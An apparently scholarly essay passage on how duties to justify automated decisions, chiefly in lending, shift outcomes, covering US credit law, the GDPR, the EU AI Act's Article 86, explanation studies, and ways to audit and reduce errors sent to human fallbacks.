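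The agency could also order a manufacturer to recall cars with a defect. Courts accepted its reasons for recalls much more readily, because it could point to parts that had failed. Mashaw and Harfst argue that the agency therefore turned from standards to recalls, although there was little evidence that recalls saved many lives.

If they are right, this is substitution on the scale of a whole agency. Each recall might be well justified, and a court examining them one at a time would find nothing wrong. The loss would be the standards the agency never proposed, which leave no decision to review. But this is a historical argument about one agency, with no comparison group. Political opposition to regulation and changes in leadership could also have led it to write fewer standards.

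Other scholars have claimed more broadly that strict judicial review "ossified" American rulemaking by making it too slow and risky. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined the volume and speed of federal regulation from 1950 to 1990 and found little evidence that ossification was a serious or widespread problem.

Their findings make it unsafe to generalise from car safety to the rest of government, but they don't settle what happened at the car safety regulator. A count of rules can also miss a change in their content, because an agency could issue as many rules as before but choose subjects on which it expected to win in court.

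### When accountability improves judgement

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on people who expected to have to justify their judgements. They found that accountability sometimes improves judgement, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes makes it worse. People are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves. It also helps if they don't know their audience's views and believe that the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares about how they reach a judgement and has a legitimate reason to ask.

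The timing matters because people who have already committed to a choice tend to defend it. The New York officers wrote their notes after each stop, but they knew beforehand that they would have to, so the order could still influence whom they stopped. Someone who learns of the requirement only after deciding has more incentive to look for an excuse.

When people know what their audience thinks, they often adopt its view. The antibiotic prompt told doctors what the guideline recommended before asking them to explain a departure from it. Following the guideline was probably right for most patients with a cold, but it would be wrong for an unusual patient whose doctor had good reasons for an exception that were hard to put into words.

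Lerner and Tetlock also found that accountability can strengthen a bias if the biased option is the easiest to justify. Trying harder may not prevent this substitution, because the extra effort can go into finding the option that is safest to defend. An audience that cares about process may help by asking how the person weighed the alternatives, including any that would have needed no explanation.

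## What reasons does the law demand of automated decisions?

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. If the bank refuses a freelancer because of "irregular income", the same reason covers everyone else with an irregular income. Giving that reason commits the bank to refusing them too, unless it can point to a relevant difference.

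This makes some decisions easier to justify than others. If the bank would refuse most people with irregular incomes anyway, it loses nothing by giving that reason. But suppose it wants to refuse this freelancer because of a combination of details that few other applicants share. Any short reason will also cover people it wants to approve. The bank can add qualifications until the reason fits only this applicant, but by then it has more or less restated the decision. Or it can apply the short reason to everyone and refuse some people it would otherwise have approved. A decision-maker who takes the commitment seriously therefore has an incentive to make the decisions a simple rule would produce.

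One could reply that this consistency is the purpose of giving reasons. A freelancer has a fair complaint if the bank refuses them for irregular income and then approves someone else in the same position. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) lists stricter adherence to legal norms among the expected benefits of making judges write reasons. Schauer himself is sympathetic to the formal side of law, which he describes in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* as "somewhat resistant to always doing the right thing in the particular case".

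How much harm this consistency does depends on how well the decision-maker spots exceptions. If the lending system would be wrong about most of the exceptions it made, it should follow the rule. But if it would usually be right, following the rule adds errors, and those errors affect the applicants whose circumstances are hardest to put into words.

### Making rules from single cases

A judge who explains one decision is often also making law for future cases, and Schauer later questioned whether judges are well placed to make good rules this way. Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), summarises Schauer's worry that a judge absorbed in one dispute will think it more typical than it is, and so write a rule that fits that dispute but works badly elsewhere. Judges may also abandon good rules too readily, because a rule that gives the right result 99% of the time looks wrong in the other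 1% of cases, where someone is likely to sue.

Sherwin agrees, but thinks traditional legal practice corrects some of these errors. A judge who has to study earlier decisions and look for analogies considers more than the case at hand. Courts can also wait until a rule has worked in many cases before treating it as binding. Sherwin says she has no data, so this is an argument about what precedent could do.

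A bank's refusal letters provide little of this correction or commitment. The bank doesn't have to follow last week's letter when it decides on the next applicant, and applicants rarely see each other's letters. The simulation with Florida court records found many contradictions between reasons that were each acceptable alone. The pressure to decide by rules should therefore be weaker for a lender than for a court, unless someone compares the letters.

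### Three legal duties

American credit law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU's AI Act each give people some right to an explanation of automated decisions that affect them.

| | US credit law | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can expect reasons | The applicant | The person the decision is about, if they ask | The person affected, if they ask |
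| Which decisions | Refusals and other adverse decisions, by people or machines | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, good or bad | Decisions based on certain high-risk systems that the person thinks harm their health, safety or rights |
| How specific | The main factors the lender actually used | How the system actually used the person's data to reach its result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
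| Does a missing reason block the decision? | No | No | No |

Under all of these laws, the decision takes effect before anyone has accepted the reasons, so none of them is a justification requirement in the strict sense. An organisation that gives poor reasons for a refusal may be sued or fined, but the refusal normally stands in the meantime. These laws can therefore change decisions only through what organisations do to avoid lawsuits and fines.

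### Refusing credit in the United States

Lenders' duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The duty also covers some decisions about existing customers, such as refusing to raise a credit limit.

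The lender can't cite its internal standards or a low score as a reason. The official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It also allows lenders to choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of credit history, where people who just passed averaged 25, and 18 points for existing debt, where they averaged 22. The shortfalls are 15 and 4, so the notice would list length of credit history first. Lenders often describe such factors with standard phrases, known as reason codes.

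Giving four reasons works well when a few factors account for most of the shortfall. If the shortfall were spread evenly over the lending system's two hundred features, four reasons would cover only 2% of it. Each reason in the notice could be accurate, and the applicant would still learn almost nothing about why the bank refused.

Regulation B also allows two of the evasive responses in the original lending example. If the bank offers a smaller loan and the applicant accepts it, this doesn't count as a refusal, so the bank doesn't have to give reasons. If the bank asks in writing for missing information and the applicant doesn't reply by a reasonable deadline, the bank has no further obligation. Both provisions have sensible uses, since many people want the smaller loan and some applications are incomplete. But they also let a system that lacks a good reason to refuse a loan reach a similar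 result without giving one.

Requiring reasons for only one outcome may also lead decision-makers to favour the other in doubtful cases, as seems to have happened with patents and, less clearly, immigration appeals. A lender has more reason than a patent examiner to resist this, because it loses money when it approves a bad loan.

### The logic of automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may use them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under Article 15, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" after an approval as well as a refusal, so the GDPR doesn't favour one outcome as the American rule does.

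The EU Court of Justice explained what this information must include in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

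The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Steve, the refused borrower in the earlier example, got such a statement, but it came from a simplified copy of the model. A company can do better by changing the income figure and running the real system again. The customer would then learn how the real system responds to income, though not whether it was right to weigh income that way.

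Companies sometimes refuse to explain a system because it is a trade secret. The court ruled that such companies must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that uses an AI system to make a decision about them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (text reproduced in activeMind.legal, *Article 86*). The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act. Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

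The right's start date is less clear. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), the ministry for social affairs, told consumers that it would apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. For the uses listed in the annex, it moved the classification rules, technical requirements and related duties to 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone Article 86. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so on a literal reading the right to an explanation has applied since then.

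But the right may not yet cover many decisions. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that until then none of its systems are high-risk, so it doesn't have to explain their decisions. A person refused a loan could reply that legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay the right. Both readings seem possible, and the amending regulation doesn't settle which is correct.

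Under the amended Act, the rules generally apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the December 2027 date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender could therefore keep an old, opaque model outside the Act by not changing its design significantly. This gives the lender a reason not to replace the model with a more readable one, which works against the purpose of a right to explanation.

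### How lenders might respond

These duties could change which system a lender builds. The lender might choose a simpler model, in which a few factors account for most refusals. To avoid complaints, it might also leave out useful variables that would look odd in a letter, such as the age of the applicant's car. Either choice improves the letters but may make the system worse at predicting who will repay.

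A lender can also avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having an officer make the real decision, because the rules apply only to solely automated decisions. Having an officer just sign off on the system's decision is unlikely to be enough. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. If the lender uses real reviewers only for cases the system can't explain, those applicants get a human decision, though discrimination law may limit how the lender chooses applicants for review.

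Adding a person to the decision makes less difference under the other two laws. American lenders must give reasons for a refusal whether a person or a system decides, and Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, which can include decisions by people.

All of these responses are predictions based on the wording of the rules and the incentives they create. Measuring them would require comparing lenders' models and decisions before and after a duty took effect, or comparing lenders subject to a duty with similar lenders that are not.

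### Readable models or targeted explanations

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask whether a regulator should limit lenders to models simple enough to understand completely, or allow complex models and control only a simple description of them.

In this scheme, the regulator chooses a few variables and finds the straight-line formula that best matches the lender's scores using those variables alone. The lender may use any model and any other information it has, as long as the weights in this formula equal those the regulator sets. In one case, the constraint roughly halved the weight on past missed payments. For a borrower with 10 percentage points more late accounts than another, this lowered the predicted risk of default by 1.1 points.

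Blattner and colleagues prove when this is better for the regulator. Let L be the lender's ideal scores and R the regulator's. When both sides care about the same applicants but want different scores, the complex model is better if

error in describing (L − R) < error in describing R

Each error is the average squared difference left after the best straight-line fit on a few variables. The regulator should allow a complex model if its own disagreement with the lender is easier to describe than good lending.

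A home-equity credit line might be a good sign in a strong economy and a bad one in a recession. If the regulator and lender disagree only about how to treat this variable, the regulator can control it and leave the rest alone. A general-purpose explanation could leave it out, because it would describe the variables that most affect the score overall, such as past defaults. If the two sides disagreed about almost everything, in ways that were hard to summarise, a simple model might be safer.

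Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 credit files of Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used 518 variables, and the simple models and the explanations used five. In one test, the regulator wanted to reduce the gap in scores between white applicants and ethnic and racial minorities. The table shows the gap in approval rates and the average squared error in predicting repayment, where lower is better.

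| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 points | 0.093 |
| Simple model that the lender prefers | 1.8 points | 0.110 |
| Simple model that the regulator prefers | 1.0 points | 0.114 |
| Complex model, general explanation | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| Complex model, explanation targeted at the gap | about 0 | 0.103 |

Limiting the lender to its preferred simple model raised the prediction error by 18%. Using the targeted explanation raised it by 10% and almost eliminated the approval gap. On these figures, requiring a fully readable model was worse for both accuracy and equality.

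The other test involved a regulator worried about a recession, and its results are less clear. The lender's simple model approved 63% of the people who would default in good times, compared with 56% for the complex model with a targeted explanation. It also approved slightly fewer of those who would repay. But the targeted constraint made the predicted probabilities less accurate in good times, with an error of 0.125 compared with 0.104 for the simple model. The lender in this test gives good times 80% of the weight, so its overall error is about 0.131 with the targeted constraint and 0.123 with the simple model. Blattner and colleagues conclude that both the lender and the regulator gain from a well-regulated complex model. By this measure, that is true compared with the simple model the regulator would choose, but not compared with the one the lender would choose.

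No lender was subject to either rule, so these effects are predictions. The theory assumes that the regulator understands the borrowers as well as the lender does, and the recession test assumes that everyone in one group of applicants would repay in good times and default in bad ones. The explanation goes to the regulator and describes the whole model, so a lender could meet every condition and still have no reason to give a particular applicant. The results make a good case against requiring simple models as a way to control lenders' behaviour, but they don't show how to give people reasons without losing accuracy.

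### When people would rather not know the reason

An explanation can improve a decision only if the person deciding looks at it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), online participants acted as loan officers and decided how to allocate real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. An AI rated one unemployed borrower as low-risk and another as high-risk. Participants chose whether to see its prediction and, in many versions of the experiment, an explanation.

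In a loan experiment described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see its explanation. Some participants received a fixed 50 cents, while others received a dollar only if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper on the experiment, reports that the second group was more likely to seek the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference nearly vanished when the researchers replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details. The participants seem to have been avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than explanations in general.

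Participants had some reason to avoid the explanations. When an explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 points more likely to move towards an equal allocation, which could cost them their bonus. But other people in the study could penalise participants for accepting biased recommendations, and the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to see the explanation.

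These effects were measured, but in an online experiment with small payments and optional explanations. The results show that an explanation can change a decision and that people may avoid the explanation for that reason. Making explanations mandatory might prevent that avoidance, but only if the officer has to read the explanation before deciding. All three laws let the organisation decide first and produce the reasons afterwards.

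Chan also found that people undervalue explanations when fairness is not at issue. In a second experiment, participants judged a loan that an AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because the borrower had spent two years out of work. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap had caused the label. They were then told that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because if the gap had caused the label, they could now discount the AI's warning. Yet they were willing to pay 25.6% less for it. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through the logic.

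A loan officer reviewing an unusual application is in much the same position. The officer may know something the system doesn't, but can't judge whether it matters without knowing what the system relied on. The second experiment suggests that officers often won't ask for an explanation, so a bank that wants them to catch such errors should show it to them automatically.

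## How can the shift be measured and reduced?

A bank's selective error covers only the cases that its system decides, so the bank would need another measure to find out how a justification requirement changes its decisions. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023), Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas illustrate the problem with a company that offers a free image-recognition service that sometimes abstains and a paid version that always answers. A customer who tests the free version sees only the answers it gives. If the free version always abstains on certain images, no amount of testing it will show how good the paid version is, because the paid version could be arbitrarily bad at those images.

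Choe and colleagues prove that an outsider can estimate the hidden performance if every kind of case has some chance of being answered. For an outside auditor to do this, the bank would have to let its system decide a small random share of the applications for which the checker accepted no justification. The bank itself can just record what its system would have decided.

### What to record

The table shows a useful record for one of the freelancers in the earlier example. The system would have approved this freelancer if it had not had to justify its decision, but it refused because "irregular income" was an easy reason to cite.

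| What the bank records | Entry for this applicant | What the entry is for |
|---|---|---|
| The system's decision before it looks for a reason | Approve | Shows what would have happened without the requirement |
| The decision it submits, and the checker's verdict | Refuse; accepted | Reveals substitution when compared with the first entry |
| The fallback's decision | None | Brings the fallback's errors into the total |
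| The type of case | Hard to articulate | Shows which applicants bear the errors |
| The right answer, as far as anyone can tell | Approve | Lets the bank count errors at all |

The right answer is often the hardest entry to fill in. A bank never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid, unless it lends to a few such people at random. It could ask experts instead, but a single expert can be unreliable. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, eight pathologists reviewed 792 suspicious skin lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them and at least five agreed on 90.9%, but the panel disagreed with the local pathologist's original diagnosis in 14.9% of cases. If a lending expert were as fallible, an audit that relied on that expert alone could contain more mistakes than the lending system makes.

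The bank can use these records to compare the fallback with the system on the same cases. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for systems that hand some cases to people. In galaxy classification, handing over more than about 30% of cases made the results worse because the model was better at the task than the people. On chest X-rays, handing cases to people raised accuracy on those cases by up to 26 percentage points for male patients. The gains for female patients were smaller and could have been due to chance.

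Palomba and colleagues also show that the usual comparison of the whole arrangement's accuracy with the model's alone dilutes the effect. In the lending example with a fallback that is wrong 40% of the time, the 275 applicants sent to the fallback face an error rate almost 26 points higher than the system's. Averaged over all 1,000 applications, the difference is only seven points.

Palomba and colleagues suggest comparing cases just above and just below the cutoff for handing a case over if nobody recorded the system's hidden decisions. A bank could do this only if its checker scored justifications, and it would learn only about those that nearly passed. The comparison wouldn't help with the nameless pattern, because the system has no justification for the checker to score.

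### A randomised test

A bank might try to predict a requirement's effect from how accurate its loan officers are on their own. This assumes that officers decide a case the same way whether or not a system has just declined to decide it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar assumption with 259 clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with breathing failure and chose treatments.

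The clinicians first decided three cases without AI. In six more cases, half of the clinicians saw all of an AI's predictions, and the other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. The table shows the results for the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
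| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions stopped clinicians from overtreating, but they missed more treatments than when they had no AI. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't. The study used written cases, and the difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) could be due to chance. The rise in missed treatments probably wasn't, so a forecast based on how clinicians perform without AI would have been too optimistic.

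A randomised test avoids this problem because it measures what the fallback actually does. The bank labels each application by type and assigns it at random to one of two groups. In one group, the system's decision stands only if its justification is accepted, and the fallback decides the other applications. In the second group, the system decides every application. The bank counts the errors in each group, including the fallback's, separately for easy and hard cases.

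With 1,000 applications and a fallback that is wrong 40% of the time, each group would contain about 150 hard cases. The bank would expect errors in about 15% of them without the requirement and 35% with it. The 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly 10 to 30 percentage points, so the test would very probably detect it. Detecting a smaller effect takes more applications. With the better checker and a fallback that is wrong 25% of the time, errors in hard cases rise from 15% to 21%, and the bank would need nearly 4,000 applications for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

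The same data can test whether the shift occurs. The bank picks easy and hard cases that the system decided equally well before it looked for reasons, then compares how often the system gave up its decisions in each group when it had to justify them.

A test on half the applications sends the loan officers only half the extra files, so it may miss the effects of overwork. Assigning whole branches to each group would fix this but take longer. The bank should run the test early, because once the system has spent years improving only at easy cases, the requirement will look better than it is.

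### Labelling hard cases without the checker

The bank has to label cases as hard to articulate without relying on the checker's verdicts. If it applied the label whenever the checker rejected a justification, the shift claim would be true by definition. One method is to have several experts decide each case and write down their reasons without seeing the checker's verdict. A case is a candidate for the label if the experts agree on the answer but not on the reason, a pattern that *LiTEx* (2025) calls within-label variation.

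In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured agreement on both answers and reasons in a task where people judge whether one sentence follows from another. They sorted the written reasons into eight types, such as noting that something is never mentioned or drawing on general knowledge. When all four people gave the same answer, the overlap between their types of reason averaged 0.76 in one dataset and 0.62 in another, where 1 means they always used the same types. Two people who sorted the same sample of reasons mostly agreed, so this labelling seems workable.

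Specialists can disagree substantially about the reasons for a judgment. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu et al., 2023) asked two human rights lawyers to mark the facts that supported their predicted outcome in each case. Their agreement averaged 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba et al., 2022) found that agreement on the visible signs of melanoma ranged from 0.05 for "structureless brown areas" to 0.55 for "shiny white streaks". Neither study was limited to cases where the experts agreed on the answer, so these figures don't show how common hard-to-articulate cases are.

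Experts may also give different reasons because a case has several good ones, which would make it easy to justify. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compared people's judgements of the same statement against a text and then against a picture. In 157 of the 391 pairs where someone kept the same answer, they gave a different reason. The bank therefore needs a second step, like the one in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), where one lawyer picked out the facts that supported a ruling and another judged whether those facts were sufficient. A case would count as hard to articulate only if experts agreed on the answer but seldom found each other's reasons sufficient.

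Cases where experts disagree belong in a separate group. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) describes skin images that a set of neural networks all misclassified, and dermatologists diagnosed only 29.6% of them correctly. These images are hard to diagnose regardless of the reasons given.

This method will miss patterns that only the system can detect, since the experts won't agree on an answer they can't see. To find those patterns, the bank has to look for cases where the system turned out to be right but no expert could give a sufficient reason. The method also takes several experts' time per case, so the bank could label only a sample.

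Radiology provides some evidence that experts can be right without being able to point to a reason. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*, found that radiologists did better than chance on mammograms from women who later developed cancer, even though no one could locate an abnormality in the images. But the signal was weak, so a rule that ignored such impressions would lose little. Researchers also disagree about what a brief look reveals. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, radiologists who saw images for half a second could detect an abnormality but located it no better than chance. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* reports that a quarter of a second was enough to detect and locate abnormalities.

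### A short audit

A bank that already has a requirement can learn a lot from a small sample. Suppose it uses the checker that accepts right and wrong decisions equally often, for which the break-even error rate of the fallback was 14.4%. It picks 100 cases at random from those sent to the fallback and finds that 36 were decided wrongly. The 95% interval is

0.36 ± 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 100) = 0.36 ± 0.094

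or roughly 27% to 45%. The whole interval is above 14.4%, so in this setting the requirement adds errors. The best estimate is about 60 extra errors per 1,000 applications, because the fallback makes 99 errors in the 275 cases it receives and the system would have made 39.5.

The 14.4% comes from the invented example. A real bank would have to estimate its own break-even rate from the decisions its system recorded before it looked for reasons. If 14 of those decisions were wrong in the same 100 cases, the interval for the break-even rate would be about 9% to 22%, still below the fallback's.

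For a bank with the better checker, the same 36 errors would not show whether the requirement was adding errors, because that bank's break-even rate of 29.8% lies inside the interval. If the fallback's error rate stayed at 36%, the bank would need to review about 230 cases to be reasonably sure that it was. A random sample of 100 would contain only about 13 easy cases, so a bank that wants to compare the two types should sample each separately. To find harmful substitution, it also has to review accepted decisions, since those cases never reach the fallback.

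### A better fallback

If the system mostly abstains or lets the fallback apply, the obvious remedy is to improve the fallback. The bank in the audit would have to cut its fallback's error rate from 36% to below 14.4%, perhaps by hiring more experienced loan officers or giving them more time per file. These changes would cost money and delay decisions, and the galaxy results show that people may still do worse than the system they replace.

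Training might help. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the share of missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

Separating the solver from the translator can also send fewer cases to the fallback, and a side channel can recover lost accuracy. But neither method would put into words the lending system's pattern that has no name.

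### Equal costs for both outcomes

Requiring reasons for both outcomes would stop decision-makers from avoiding the requirement by choosing the outcome that needs no reasons, as patent examiners seem to have done. But one outcome may still be easier to justify than the other. The bank in the freelancer example required reasons for both, and the system still refused good applicants.

A better target is for correct approvals and correct refusals to pass the check equally often. The bank can measure both rates from its records. If 95% of correct refusals pass but only 60% of correct approvals do, the bank could ask for stronger evidence that the reason cited for a refusal predicts default, or accept more kinds of reasons for approvals.

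The main drawback is the extra work of justifying decisions that used to need no justification. Writing a reason for each approved loan may be practical, but a police officer can't write one for every person they don't stop. Stricter standards for refusals would also send more correct refusals to the fallback.

### A track record as a justification

If the system is usually right about applicants with the nameless pattern, the bank could let it cite this record as grounds for its decisions. For example, the checker might accept as a justification that the system has been right in 85% of such cases, compared with 64% for loan officers. In the audit example, returning the 240 hard cases to the system would reduce the errors in them from about 86 to 36. This remedy addresses abstention in cases where the system is accurate but can't explain its decisions.

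Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, cite an argument by Ghassemi and colleagues that thorough testing can address doubts about a medical AI system's reliability even if the system doesn't explain its decisions. Chanda and colleagues think doctors need explanations as well. In their experiment, clinicians told melanomas from moles with 66.2% accuracy on their own, 72.3% with an AI's predictions, and 73.2% when the AI also explained its predictions. The last increase could be due to chance. The explanations did increase clinicians' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses.

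The most serious drawback of a track record is that it gives an individual nothing specific to contest. An applicant who learns that the bank decides correctly for 85% of people like them can't point to a false fact or a misapplied rule. The 15% whom the bank treated wrongly can't show that they are in that group. Applicants also can't learn from the record how the system used their own data, which the GDPR entitles them to know when a decision is fully automated.

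A bank could accept an AI system's track record as justification for approvals only, since applicants rarely contest them, but approvals would then be easier to justify than refusals. Track records seem better suited to justifying decisions such as which X-ray a radiologist should read first, where an individual has less need for a personal reason and the right answer is soon known.

A track record can mislead in other ways. The bank chooses which cases count as similar, and a good average can hide a small group that the system usually gets wrong. Past accuracy may not last through a recession. To keep the record up to date, the bank has to keep checking random cases, including some it would otherwise refuse, and it will lose money on some of those loans.

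### Warnings instead of abstention

When a system abstains, the person who takes over usually doesn't see its estimate. *Unequal Uncertainty* compares this with "selective friction", in which the person sees the uncertain prediction with a warning about how uncertain it is. The paper argues that friction is the safer choice under the UK's Equality Act 2010.

The legal argument is mainly about indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. A confidence threshold is neutral on its face, but models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so their members may face more delays and more inconsistent human decisions. An organisation can defend such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as accurate lending. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues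 that abstention would probably fail this test, partly because friction could achieve the same aim with less harm. It accepts that friction could also be unlawful if reviewers count a low-confidence warning against the applicant.

No experiment has tested this argument about how courts might reason. The clinicians' results don clearly count against it, although they did slightly better when the AI's wrong predictions were hidden. When those predictions were shown, they came without any warning, and about 89% of the predictions that the researchers withheld were wrong. A justification requirement withholds mostly right decisions. In the lending example, the system would have been right in about 86% of the cases it passed on, so its estimate is probably worth showing.

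With a justification requirement, officers would be warned that the system predicts a default but has no acceptable reason for the prediction. The drawback is that they may simply follow the estimate. If they always did, their error rate would equal the break-even rate of 14.4%, and the bank would be paying them to reproduce the system's decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* suggests requiring reviewers to record why they agree or disagree, but this slows them down and creates a new justification requirement for people who may also struggle to put the case into words.

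### Reasons for abstaining

When the classifier by Lenders and colleagues withholds a prediction that looks discriminatory, it gives the reviewer a readable rule. It also compares the person being assessed with the ten most similar people from a favoured group, such as white men, and the ten most similar from outside it. If the rate of good outcomes is more than 30 percentage points higher among the ten from the favoured group, the classifier marks the prediction as unfair and shows the reviewer the comparison.

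In one example, the model predicted low incomes for two Black women in management, while most similar white men had high incomes. The first woman worked fewer hours and had less education than many of those men, so a reviewer might let the prediction stand. The second matched them on both, which would be a good reason to override her prediction.

Lenders and colleagues tested the method on predicting income, with the classifier deciding 80% of cases. For one type of model, accuracy on the decided cases was 83% with ordinary abstention and 80% with the new method, but the largest gap between groups in the share of high earners missed fell from 40 percentage points to 20. On a second task, predicting reoffending, the new method was as accurate as ordinary abstention but improved fairness less than it had on the income task.

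Besides losing accuracy, the method reverses some predictions without human review once it reaches its limit on abstentions. It reverses the suspect predictions with the lowest confidence, which is a form of substitution, and some of those predictions may have been right. Lenders and colleagues have not yet tested whether reviewers make better decisions when they see the comparisons.
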